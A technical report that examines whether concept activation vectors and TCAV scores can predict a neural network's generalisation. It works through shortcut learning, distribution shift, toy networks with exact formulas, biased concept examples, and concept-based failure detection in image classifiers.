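# Concept activation vectors as a measure of whether a neural network generalises

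## Concept activation vectors, generalisation and shortcuts explained

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents something people recognise, such as stripes or the colour red. Researchers learn the direction from example inputs, then use it to estimate whether the concept is in a new input and whether the network's answer responds to it. A more ambitious use would be to predict from these estimates whether the network will generalise, meaning give right answers on data it did not see in training. An ordinary test may not show this, because a network can pass it for the wrong reasons, as happened in a study of hip fractures.

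Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on 17,587 radiographs from a New York hospital system and tested it on 5,970 from other patients. It reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked fracture image gets a higher score than a randomly picked image without a fracture, so guessing gives 0.5. They then kept all 207 fracture images in the test set but matched them with fracture-free images from patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. The AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on how the hospital had handled the patient, including the department, the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. The network had relied almost entirely on information about the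 patients and their handling by the hospital, and had learned very little about how fractures look in bone.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, summarise the case by saying that the network relied on the scanner type. This is plausible, since Badgeley and colleagues could recover the scanner model from the network's image features with an AUC of 1.00. But they matched on the scanner together with many other variables and never isolated its effect, so the data show only that the network relied on some mixture of patient and hospital variables, probably including the scanner. Not every hip network has this fault. One by Gale and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, though there were fewer variables to match on.

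### From concept examples to a vector

The first step in building a CAV is to pick a layer and split the network there. Everything up to the layer is a function g, which turns an input x into a list of numbers, the activation g(x). Everything after it is a function h, which turns the activation into a score for each class. The network's score for class k is hₖ(g(x)). In the hip study, g was Inception-v3, an existing image network that produced 2,048 numbers per radiograph, and h was a small classifier fitted on top.

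*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced the procedure for finding a concept in such a layer. The analyst gathers concept examples: inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and random inputs for contrast. Thirty photographs from a search engine were enough in one of the paper's experiments. The analyst runs both sets through g and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the CAV, written v, is the vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the concept side. The procedure does not change the network, and the concept need not be one of the network's classes.

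CAV accuracy is the share of concept examples held back from training that this classifier labels correctly. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high for colours in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

The CAV then yields two numbers for any single input. With v scaled to length one, the concept presence score is

p(x) = g(x) · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. It measures how far the activation lies along the CAV, and it has meaning only against a threshold or against the scores of other inputs. There are variants. Kim and colleagues sorted images by cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of g(x). *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses a logistic regression that gives a probability that the concept is there.

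Concept sensitivity concerns the output. It is the rate at which the class score changes when one nudges the activation along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(g(x) + εv) − hₖ(g(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ lists the slope of the class score with respect to each activation. For example, if a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and an input's activation is (2, 1), the presence score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If the gradient at that point is (1, −1), the sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The activation has a large component along the CAV, but a little more of the concept would lower the class score. Presence and sensitivity can have opposite signs like this on any input because only sensitivity depends on hₖ.

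The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") turns sensitivities into one number for a whole class:

TCAV score = (inputs of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of class k)

The TCAV score counts how many of a class's inputs have a positive sensitivity to the concept and ignores how large each sensitivity is, so a class scores 1 whether its inputs are all weakly or all strongly positive. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out the extreme case in which only linear operations follow the chosen layer. The gradient is then the same for all inputs, so the score from any one CAV is exactly 0 or 1.

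A linear classifier returns a vector for any two sets of images, even two random ones. To exclude meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They accept the concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average TCAV score is 0.5, which would mean no consistent effect. In their work on zebras, this test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had scored high in one layer. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's average score with that of CAVs trained only on random images, which is often close to 0.5 but need not be.

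Averaging the TCAV score over several independent runs also reduces its variance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often does not shrink this way, because a sensitivity close to zero can change sign however precise the CAV is. One run may therefore give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5. Averaging the scores does not correct a bias in the concept images, which every run shares.

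### Readable, present, used

Three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: the concept can be read from the layer, the concept is in this image, and the network's answer depends on the concept.

CAV accuracy is evidence of whether a concept can be read from a network's activations. Papers often make a stronger claim. *FastCAV* (2025) treats poor separation as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) allows the converse reading, that high accuracy means the network has encoded it. The hip study shows that "encoded" may mean little. Badgeley and colleagues used features that Inception-v3 had learned from everyday photographs, without retraining them on radiographs. From those features they could still predict all 20 of the variables they tried better than chance, including the scanner and whether the order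 was urgent. The features had not been trained for fracture detection, so that task cannot explain why they contained information about the scanner. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out that researchers train such classifiers separately from the network, so a classifier may find a correlation that the network does not use.

The presence score estimates a concept's presence in an input, and the estimate is only as good as the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. None showed a chief executive, but suits and ties may have brought the pattern into the concept examples.

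Sensitivity comes closest to showing whether a network uses a concept, though it too can mislead. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The concept red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is irrelevant to that class. Yet the network recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably was not using red. The CAV for red had become partly a CAV for triangles. Sensitivity measures exactly how the class score changes along the direction v, but v may not represent the concept it is labelled with.

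### Generalisation and shortcuts

Researchers usually estimate generalisation by setting aside part of the data at random before training. Training and test data are then i.i.d., meaning that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the two sets differ only by chance. The generalisation gap is performance on the training data minus performance on the test data. A small gap shows that the network has not merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't show which rule the network has learned.

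In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images from the same distribution (i.i.d. data), but its accuracy fell to chance when they controlled for location. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three do equally well on i.i.d. data, so no i.i.d. test can distinguish them.

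A shortcut is a feature, like location in the star and moon images, that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the task. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets: of all possible rules, some fit the training data, fewer also work on an i.i.d. test set, and fewer still keep working when the data change in ways that people think should not matter. They concede that the intended rule is a matter of human expectation, and nothing in the star and moon images marks shape as the right answer.

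Shortcut learning is also studied under the names "spurious correlations" and the "Clever Hans" effect (after a horse that seemed to do sums). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that research under these three names has split into communities that rarely cite one another. They add that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development and drops only in use.

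### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the network later meets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the main kinds with a little algebra. They treat an input x as made of core features c, which belong to the label everywhere, and attributes a, such as a background or a scanner. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of label y as

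P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

They assume that the relation between the core features and the label stays the same, while the attribute factor and the class factor P(y) can change.

The inputs may change, with attributes that were rare or absent in training becoming common, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Class frequencies may change, so that fractures become more or less common. The link between shortcut and label may also change. For example, patients on one scanner may have more fractures in the training data but not in the new data. If the link disappears, the shortcut no longer helps the network predict the label, and if the link reverses, using the shortcut favours the wrong label.

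The hip study contains two of these changes. In one control test, Badgeley and colleagues randomly dropped fracture-free images until fractures made up half the set instead of 3%. The AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77, as expected of a measure that does not depend on class frequencies. The network failed on the fully matched test set, which had the same even split but no link between fracture and the hospital variables. Real shifts seldom involve only one change, and matching also raised the average age from 67 to 74.

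Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved robustness to some kinds of shift but not others. A claim that a score predicts accuracy under shift therefore needs to state which kind of shift.

Average accuracy is a poor guide when a shortcut works for most of the data. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst. Each group is usually a combination of a class and an attribute, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of face photographs often used to predict hair colour. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that CelebA is 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. A network that classified every woman correctly and every man as non-blond would have an average accuracy of 99%, but an accuracy of zero on blond men, its worst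 group.

Real networks fail less completely. On Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, the smallest group in the training data has 56 images out of 4,795. Ordinary training reached 60% accuracy on the minority groups, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). However, the measure requires someone to think of the attribute and label it. Delzer and Bender also found that choosing between models becomes unreliable when minority examples are scarce in the validation data.

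### The hypothesis in testable form

Kim and colleagues proposed their method as a way to explain networks. They wanted a method that people with little machine-learning expertise could apply to any concept without retraining the network, and that would describe a whole class with one number. They did not aim to forecast accuracy on new data, although they checked TCAV scores against test accuracy in one experiment that used images with captions printed on them.

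They did notice a link with errors in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high TCAV score, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. This suggests a connection, but the evidence is from one class in one network, and the explanation came after the errors were known. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) comes nearer to measuring robustness. It uses shifts in activations as evidence of whether the arrangement of concepts stays stable on unseen or shifted inputs.

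The idea that concept scores measure generalisation can mean any of the following:

1. Concept presence in an input predicts a correct answer on that input.
2. A network's concept scores predict its accuracy on i.i.d. test data.
3. A network's concept scores predict its accuracy under a stated distribution shift.

A researcher can test the claim about single inputs with one network and a few thousand labelled inputs. Testing the two claims about accuracy requires many networks, because each network has only one accuracy on a given test set to compare with its concept scores.

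A concept score's success in predicting accuracy on i.i.d. data would not carry over to shifted data either. If someone trained fifty hip-fracture networks and measured how sensitive each was to a scanner CAV, the networks that relied most on the scanner might well do best on the ordinary test set, where the scanner helps, and worst on the matched one. The concept score would then correlate positively with accuracy on the ordinary set and negatively on the matched set.

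## What a concept score implies in theory

The fifty imagined hip-fracture networks suggest that a higher concept score can go with higher accuracy on one test set and lower accuracy on another. A network with a layer of just two activations is enough to show why, and it can be solved by hand. The two worked examples below are original to this report.

### Two networks with the same score for the object

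Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The first activation, a₁, represents the object and equals y plus noise from a standard normal distribution. The second, a₂, represents the background s, which is also +1 or −1 and equals y in 95% of the training inputs. Network A outputs a₁ + 3a₂ and network B outputs a₁. Each network predicts +1 if its output is positive and −1 if negative.

| | Network A: a₁ + 3a₂ | Network B: a₁ |
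|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when s equals y in 95% of inputs | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy when s is independent of y | 51.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy when s is always the opposite of y | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| TCAV score for the object | 1 | 1 |
| TCAV score for the background | 1 | 0 |

When the background matches the label, A is almost always right, because it errs only if the noise pushes a₁ more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction. When the background contradicts the label, A is right only 2.3% of the time, because the noise has to push a₁ more than two standard deviations towards the correct label. B does not use the background, so its accuracy is the same in both cases.

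The CAV for the object is (1, 0) and the CAV for the background is (0, 1). The gradient of the score for class +1 is (1, 3) in A and (1, 0) in B. The sensitivity to the object is therefore 1 in both networks, so testing only the object would not distinguish them. CAV accuracy and presence scores for the object would not either, because they are computed from a layer that the two networks share. Only the sensitivity to the background, which is 3 in A and 0 in B, distinguishes them.

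B's score of 0 is fragile. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that zero and negative sensitivities both give a TCAV score of 0, so B would get the same score if it treated the background as evidence against the class. With a CAV fitted to real examples, B's score could also flip between 0 and 1, since its sensitivity is zero apart from the error in the CAV. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of an input as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples behind the CAV. The chance of a positive sign is then

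P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If μ is zero, the chance is one half for every N, which accounts for the instability that Wenkmann and Garreau found. Over many runs B's background score would average about 0.5 and A's would stay at 1, so repetition still separates the two.

Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the count of positive signs with a smooth function. In the version they consider best founded, each input contributes Φ(S/τ), where S is the input's sensitivity and τ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across possible CAVs. Under their model, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. It describes the sign better than the count does, but it does not measure strength, because with enough concept examples even a very small positive sensitivity scores close to 1, just as a large one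 does.

How strongly a network relies on a concept affects its accuracy. Network C outputs a₁ + 1.47a₂, the best possible rule for the training distribution. Its accuracy is 96.0% on that distribution, 65.6% when the background is independent of the label, and 31.9% when the background always indicates the opposite label. It has the same TCAV scores as network A, 1 for the object and 1 for the background, but its accuracy falls much less than A's under both shifts.

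All these accuracies come from one formula. For a network that outputs a₁ + r·a₂, on data where the background matches the label with probability q,

accuracy = q · Φ(1 + r) + (1 − q) · Φ(1 − r)

The TCAV score for the background gives the sign of the network's weight r, and the sensitivity gives r itself. Neither measures the probability q, a property of the data that also affects accuracy. When q is one half, accuracy falls steadily as r grows from zero. When q is 0.95, accuracy rises until r reaches 1.47 and then falls. Even a perfect measurement of r would therefore correlate positively with ordinary test accuracy among networks that rely on the background a little, and negatively among networks that rely on it a lot.

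### When only linear operations follow the layer

These small networks are instances of the extreme case that Nicolson and colleagues pointed out, in which everything after the chosen layer is linear. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, give the proof. The score for class k is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and its gradient is the list of weights:

hₖ(a) = wₖ · a + bₖ

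S(x) = wₖ · v

TCAV score = 1 if wₖ · v > 0, and 0 otherwise

The result does not depend on the input x, so for a fixed network and a fixed CAV, the TCAV score is the same on the training data, on an i.i.d. test set, on images from another hospital and on pure noise. Network A's accuracy falls from 95.1% to 2.3% while its scores do not change. If the small classifier on top of the hip-fracture features were linear, the TCAV score for the scanner would also have been the same on the ordinary and matched test sets, although the network failed on the matched one.

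This case is common. Aslam and colleagues note that it includes the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of image networks, because a single linear layer follows the pooling layer. A network's TCAV scores at that layer can differ between datasets only if the analyst fits a new CAV for each dataset, and any difference then reflects the concept examples. Two networks can still get different scores because their weights differ.

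The result concerns the raw class score. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, define sensitivity on the predicted probability of the class instead, and the softmax function that turns raw scores into probabilities is not linear. If pⱼ is the probability of class j, the gradient of pₖ is

∇pₖ = pₖ · (wₖ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ)

With two classes this reduces to p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂). Its size varies between inputs but its sign does not, so the TCAV score is still 0 or 1. With three or more classes the sign can vary too. The two definitions can also disagree on one input. For example, if moving along the CAV raises the raw score of class 1 by one unit and that of class 2 by two, the probability of class 1 falls.

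Before a nonlinear layer, the TCAV score can change with the data and may even rise and fall with accuracy. Suppose a network outputs a₁(1 + a₂) and answers +1 if the output is positive, −1 if negative, and guesses if zero. This network uses the object when the background is +1 and ignores it when the background is −1. For class +1, the TCAV score for the object is the share of inputs with background +1: 0.95 in training, 0.5 when the background is independent of the label, and 0 when the background is always the opposite of the label. The network's accuracy on that class in these cases is 82.4%, 67.1% and 50%.

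Nonlinearity can also hide a shortcut. Suppose we replace 3a₂ in network A with 3·tanh(5a₂), which is steep around zero and almost flat at +1 and −1. The new network gives practically the same output as A on every input, so it has the same accuracy and fails in the same way, but its sensitivity to the background is 0.003 instead of 3. The sensitivity is low because the gradient measures the effect of a very small step, while changing the background from one value to the other is a large step.

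In real networks, how much the score can vary with the data depends on the layer. Aslam and colleagues compared scores at the last layers of several networks with those at the layer where their theorem applies, measuring agreement as one minus the average absolute difference. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before that one, but for a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs it fell from 1.000 one layer back to 0.244 five layers back. Scores from the end of a network are therefore often close to a value that cannot change with the data.

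### A concept vector learned from biased examples

Both sets of scores so far are for CAVs that point exactly at the object and the background. In practice, an analyst has to learn the CAVs from examples, and those examples may contain the same shortcut as the training data.

In the second example, the concept c is +1 when the object is present and −1 when it is absent. The first activation, a₁, is c plus standard normal noise. The second, a₂, is the background b plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The background b equals c in 95% of the concept examples. The true direction for the object is again (1, 0).

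A standard way to separate two groups is the linear discriminant,

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The averages here are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9), so their difference is (2, 1.8). The variance within a group is 1 for a₁. For a₂ it is 0.44, of which 0.25 comes from the noise and 0.19 from the examples whose background does not match. The two activations do not covary within a group, so the discriminant divides each difference by its variance and gives (2, 4.09). This vector lies about 64 degrees from the object axis, closer to the background than to the object.

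The difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, skips the division. It is (2, 1.8), about 42 degrees from the object axis.

| Direction | Angle from the object axis | CAV accuracy on held-out biased examples | Accuracy on balanced examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 64° | 94.6% | 60.8% |
| Difference of means | 42° | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Object axis | 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% |

In the balanced examples, the background is independent of the object. The direction with the highest CAV accuracy represents the concept worst, and the correct direction has the lowest accuracy. CAV accuracy is an i.i.d. test of a small classifier, so a shortcut that works in both the training and test examples raises it.

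A CAV's accuracy also only loosely determines its direction. Turning the vector by 22 degrees, from the discriminant to the difference of means, lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) similarly shows, on toy data in two and three dimensions, that the classifier's loss stays low even when the vector is rotated considerably.

These errors also affect sensitivity. A network that outputs only a₂ relies entirely on the background, so its sensitivity to the true object direction is zero. If the discriminant, scaled to length one as (0.44, 0.90), is used as the object direction instead, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the TCAV score for the object is 1, the highest possible. The difference of means gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and the same TCAV score.

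Conversely, a network could generalise well despite low CAV accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart with a linear last layer. The network may place the striped animals, tigers and zebras, in opposite corners of the activation space, with lions and cows in the other two. A linear layer can then separate all four animals, but no straight line separates striped from plain. The best linear classifier gets only three of the four groups right, so the network has no usable CAV for stripes.

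### Classifier weights and activation patterns

The discriminant and the difference of means disagree because they answer different questions. The discriminant weights the activations so as to predict the concept. The difference of means describes how the activations change when the concept is there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew this distinction for brain recordings, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought it to CAVs. Their pattern CAV is the covariance between each activation and the concept label t, divided by the variance of the label:

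v = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

For a label with two values this points in the same direction as the difference of means.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the weights differ from the pattern. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so a perfect linear predictor has the weights (1, −1), even though x₂ contains none of the signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because raising s by one unit raises x₁ by one and leaves x₂ unchanged. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar two-variable problem and finds that many popular explanation methods give the suppressor some importance, although it is independent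 of the class. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) finds that the weight on the suppressor stays nonzero even after preprocessing that removes the correlation between the variables.

The weights (1, −1) are better than the pattern for estimating whether the concept is in an input, because they cancel the disturbance, but they are worse for measuring sensitivity. For example, the output of a network that returns only x₂ does not depend on the signal, yet its sensitivity along (1, −1) is negative, while its sensitivity along the pattern is zero. Pahde and colleagues likewise recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept and patterns for applications that need its direction.

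In one of their toy experiments, a network has the weights (1, −1) and the concept has the direction (1, 1), so the concept cannot affect the output. The pattern CAV gives a sensitivity of zero. The CAV from a linear classifier gives a positive or negative sensitivity depending on the angle of the surrounding noise. They trace this to the classifier's preference for directions in which the noise is small. If the concept lies along the first axis, some noise is equal in all directions with variance σ², and further noise of variance 1 runs at an angle θ from the second axis, the best classifier for a first weight of 1 has the second weight

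w₂ = −(sin θ · cos θ) / (σ² + cos² θ)

With σ = 0.5 and θ = 45°, this is −0.67, which puts the vector about 34 degrees away from the concept.

Rescaling an activation also affects the two kinds of CAV differently. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one activation by γ multiplies the matching entry of the pattern CAV by γ, but divides the matching weight in an ordinary logistic regression by γ. This can change a TCAV score without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a network outputs a₁ − a₂, with the activations of the second example. The discriminant (2, 4.09) gives a sensitivity of −2.09 and a TCAV score of 0. If a₂ is multiplied by ten inside the layer and the next weight is divided by ten, every output stays the same. But the discriminant becomes (2, 0.41) and the gradient becomes (1, −0.1), so the sensitivity is 1.96 and the TCAV score is 1. The pattern CAV gives a sensitivity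 of 0.1 both times.

The choice of method also matters in trained networks. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on networks that sort CelebA faces into blond and non-blond. In the last convolutional block of an Inception network, the average TCAV score for non-blond was 0.533 (not significant) with a linear classifier and 1.000 with the difference of means. They took the scores near 1 as a sign that the vector pointed in the right direction, since about 99% of blond people in the dataset wear no necktie. But necktie wearers tend to be men, and blond men are rare in CelebA, so a vector that partly represented men could give the same scores.

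Pattern CAVs do not solve this last problem. Pahde and colleagues show that added noise leaves the expected pattern CAV unchanged if the noise is independent of the concept label. The background in the second example is not independent of the label, so the difference of means is still 42 degrees off. If the concept examples are balanced so that background and object vary independently, both formulas give exactly the direction (1, 0).

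Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can use the background even when the object is not noisy. They assume that the layer keeps the concept's own features separate from all others, and that the concept's features alone classify every example correctly. Their classifier maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. If the other features also agree with the concept label on the examples nearest to the boundary, the classifier will give those other features some weight.

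Two examples show why. One, at (1, 1), has the concept, and the other, at (−1, −1), does not. Only the first coordinate belongs to the concept. Both examples are at a distance of 1 from a boundary based on that coordinate alone, but 1.41 from a diagonal boundary, so the classifier uses the diagonal one even though both boundaries classify the examples correctly. A CAV with 100% accuracy may therefore still point partly along a feature that isn't part of the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that, on the network's own task, a classifier of this kind will likewise use a spurious feature even when the proper features already give perfect accuracy.

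### When the concept and the shortcut always occur together

So far, 5% of the concept examples had a background that did not match the object, and only these examples can separate the two. Without them, the background appears in exactly the images that contain the object, so the labels for "object" and "background" are identical. A training procedure then receives the same activations and labels for both concepts and must return the same vector. In the second example, perfect correlation gives a difference of means of (2, 2) and a discriminant of (2, 8), whether the analyst calls the concept "object" or "background".

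The two concepts would then have the same CAV accuracy, the same presence score on every input and the same TCAV score in every network. A better fitting method cannot separate them, because the data lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Separating them requires new examples with the object on another background, pairs of images that differ only in the object, or knowledge of which activations encode which feature.

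A small concept set can show a perfect correlation by chance. Thirty photographs of the concept were enough in one experiment by Kim and colleagues. With a match rate of 95%, a set of that size would have about a 21% chance of containing no mismatches.

### The vector as a random quantity

A CAV varies with the examples that happen to be in the two sets, and *Concept activation vectors* makes this precise by treating it as a random vector. If the n₊ concept examples have mean activation μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, and the n₋ non-concept examples have mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋, then the difference of means has

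expected value = μ₊ − μ₋

covariance = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

The vector's covariance shrinks as the example sets grow, but its expected value stays the same, so adding examples does not remove a bias they share. In the second example, the expected vector is (2, 1.8), which is 42 degrees from the object direction. With fifty examples in each set, the standard deviations of the two entries are about 0.20 and 0.13. With five thousand, they are a tenth of that, and the vector is still centred on the same direction. A significance test over repeated runs would detect a stable effect, but it would be the effect of a mixture of object and background.

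The same paper shows that several published methods are effectively the same. FastCAV, which subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the concept examples, gives exactly half the difference of means when the two sets are equally large. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, approaches the same direction as the penalty grows. In the second example, increasing the penalty alone could therefore turn the vector from about 64 degrees towards 42.

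The theory also predicts CAV accuracy. Projecting new examples onto the vector gives two roughly bell-shaped distributions, one for examples with the concept and one for examples without it. Their overlap determines the error, which can be calculated from the two means and two variances. For the discriminant in the second example, the formula predicts 95.4% accuracy with many training examples, close to the exact 94.6%. The small difference arises because the background forms two clumps instead of a single bell shape. None of the means or variances involves the network's answers, its task or the data it will later be given.

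Non-concept examples matter as much as concept examples, since μ₋ enters the expected value in the same way as μ₊. The concept examples in the second example average (1, 0.9). If the non-concept examples show no object and an even mix of backgrounds, they average (−1, 0) and the vector is 24 degrees off. If they have the same backgrounds as the concept examples, they average (−1, 0.9), the difference is (2, 0), and the vector is exactly right. Random images, the usual choice, therefore do not cancel a background that is typical of the concept. *Concept activation vectors* also demonstrates a deliberate attack that manipulated the CAV in a ResNet-18 to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards chosen signs. Ordinary carelessness would do less damage than this worst case.

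### Conditions for a score to carry information

A concept score could help predict accuracy under a stated shift if it measured r, the network's reliance on the shortcut, and if the analyst knew how q would change. Measuring r requires concept examples that separate the shortcut from everything that usually accompanies it. It also requires a score that preserves the size of the shortcut's effect relative to the object's. The ratio of shortcut sensitivity to object sensitivity is 3 in network A, 1.47 in network C and 0 in network B, which ranks them correctly for data where the background is independent of the label. The TCAV score is the same for A and C.

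The analyst must also have tested every shortcut whose link to the label will change. A low sensitivity to the background does not show whether the network relies on an untested shortcut, such as the scanner or hospital department. The object must also remain as easy to recognise as before. If the noise in a₁ doubled, B's accuracy would drop from 84.1% to 69.1%, although B uses no shortcut and all its sensitivities would stay the same.

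For single inputs, a concept's presence score predicts errors only if the network uses that concept. Network B is right 98% of the time when a₁ is 2 and the object is clearly visible, and 60% of the time when a₁ is 0.2, so the presence score predicts its errors well. In network A, the background outweighs the object whenever a₁ is between −3 and 3. If the background is independent of the label, A is right half the time in that range, however visible the object is.

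## Do concepts found in an input predict a correct answer?

The owner of a real network does not know whether it relies on the object, like network B, or mostly on the background, like network A. The owner can still measure whether the concepts found in an image predict a correct answer, and in published tests they usually do. However, simpler signals such as the network's own confidence often predict errors about as well, and none of the tests deliberately changed the link between a shortcut and the label.

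### Concepts shared by pairs of classes

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) defines concepts by class membership alone, so that its check needs no human labelling. Each group of classes gets one concept, which stands for whatever those classes share and the others lack. Cats, dogs and zebras give seven concepts: one for each animal, one for each pair and one for all three. K classes give 2ᴷ − 1 concepts, which soon becomes unmanageable, so the experiments used only pairs. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then has 45 concepts. Each class has nine of them, which for cats include cat/dog and cat/truck.

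To detect the concepts, they froze a trained network and attached a new output layer to one of its hidden layers. Each output is a logistic regression that estimates the probability of one concept, and the concept counts as present above 0.5. The weights of each output are in effect a CAV, with all the training images of two classes as its positive examples. At test time they compared the detected concepts with the list for the class that the network had predicted:

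agreement = (concepts detected or absent as the list requires) / (all concepts)

They accepted a prediction if the agreement reached a threshold. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the threshold was 1, so all 45 detectors had to match. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.98.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy when concepts match (share of images) | Accuracy when they do not (share of images) |
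|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.93 (91%) | 0.48 (9%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.99 (70%) | 0.77 (30%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.65 (84%) | 0.30 (16%) |

Predictions with matching concepts were much more accurate on all three datasets, but many wrong predictions also had matching concepts. On CIFAR-10, the network was wrong on about 11% of the test images. Images with both a wrong answer and matching concepts made up 6.6% of the test set, which is more than half of the errors.

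Part of the difference comes from how hard the images are. Nanda and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images for one second each and asked them to name the class. People were right 91.25% of the time on images with matching concepts and 83.19% of the time on the rest. On images that the network got wrong despite matching concepts, people were right 83.7% of the time, so the check also accepted many images that people find difficult.

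These concepts need not be recognisable to a person. For example, cats and trucks may share no visible feature that the other eight classes lack. Whether a concept should be present depends only on the class label, so the 45 detectors together form a second classifier for the same ten classes, trained on the same images and using the same network's activations. The check therefore measures whether this second classifier agrees with the network.

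A network's own confidence gives much the same information as the concept check. Nanda and colleagues calibrated the network's output probabilities, rescaling them to fit observed accuracy better, and used them alone to accept the same share of predictions. The accuracy of the accepted predictions was very similar. The concept check did better against adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to force a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, an attack that also had to produce matching concepts moved the image an average distance of 5.31 from the original, compared with 0.35 for an attack on the calibrated probabilities. People spotted the larger changes 85% of the time.

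### Concepts with names

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, used concepts that people can read, such as "humps on back" for a camel. Their method, ORCA, relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to place matching pairs close together in one space. For the smaller datasets, they asked the language model GPT-3.5 for visual features of each class and picked the most distinctive ones by hand. ORCA computes the similarity between an image and every concept of every class, sorts the results and keeps the K highest, where K is the number of concepts per class. In the simple version,

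answer = the class with the most concepts among the top K

confidence = (number of that class's concepts among the top K) / K

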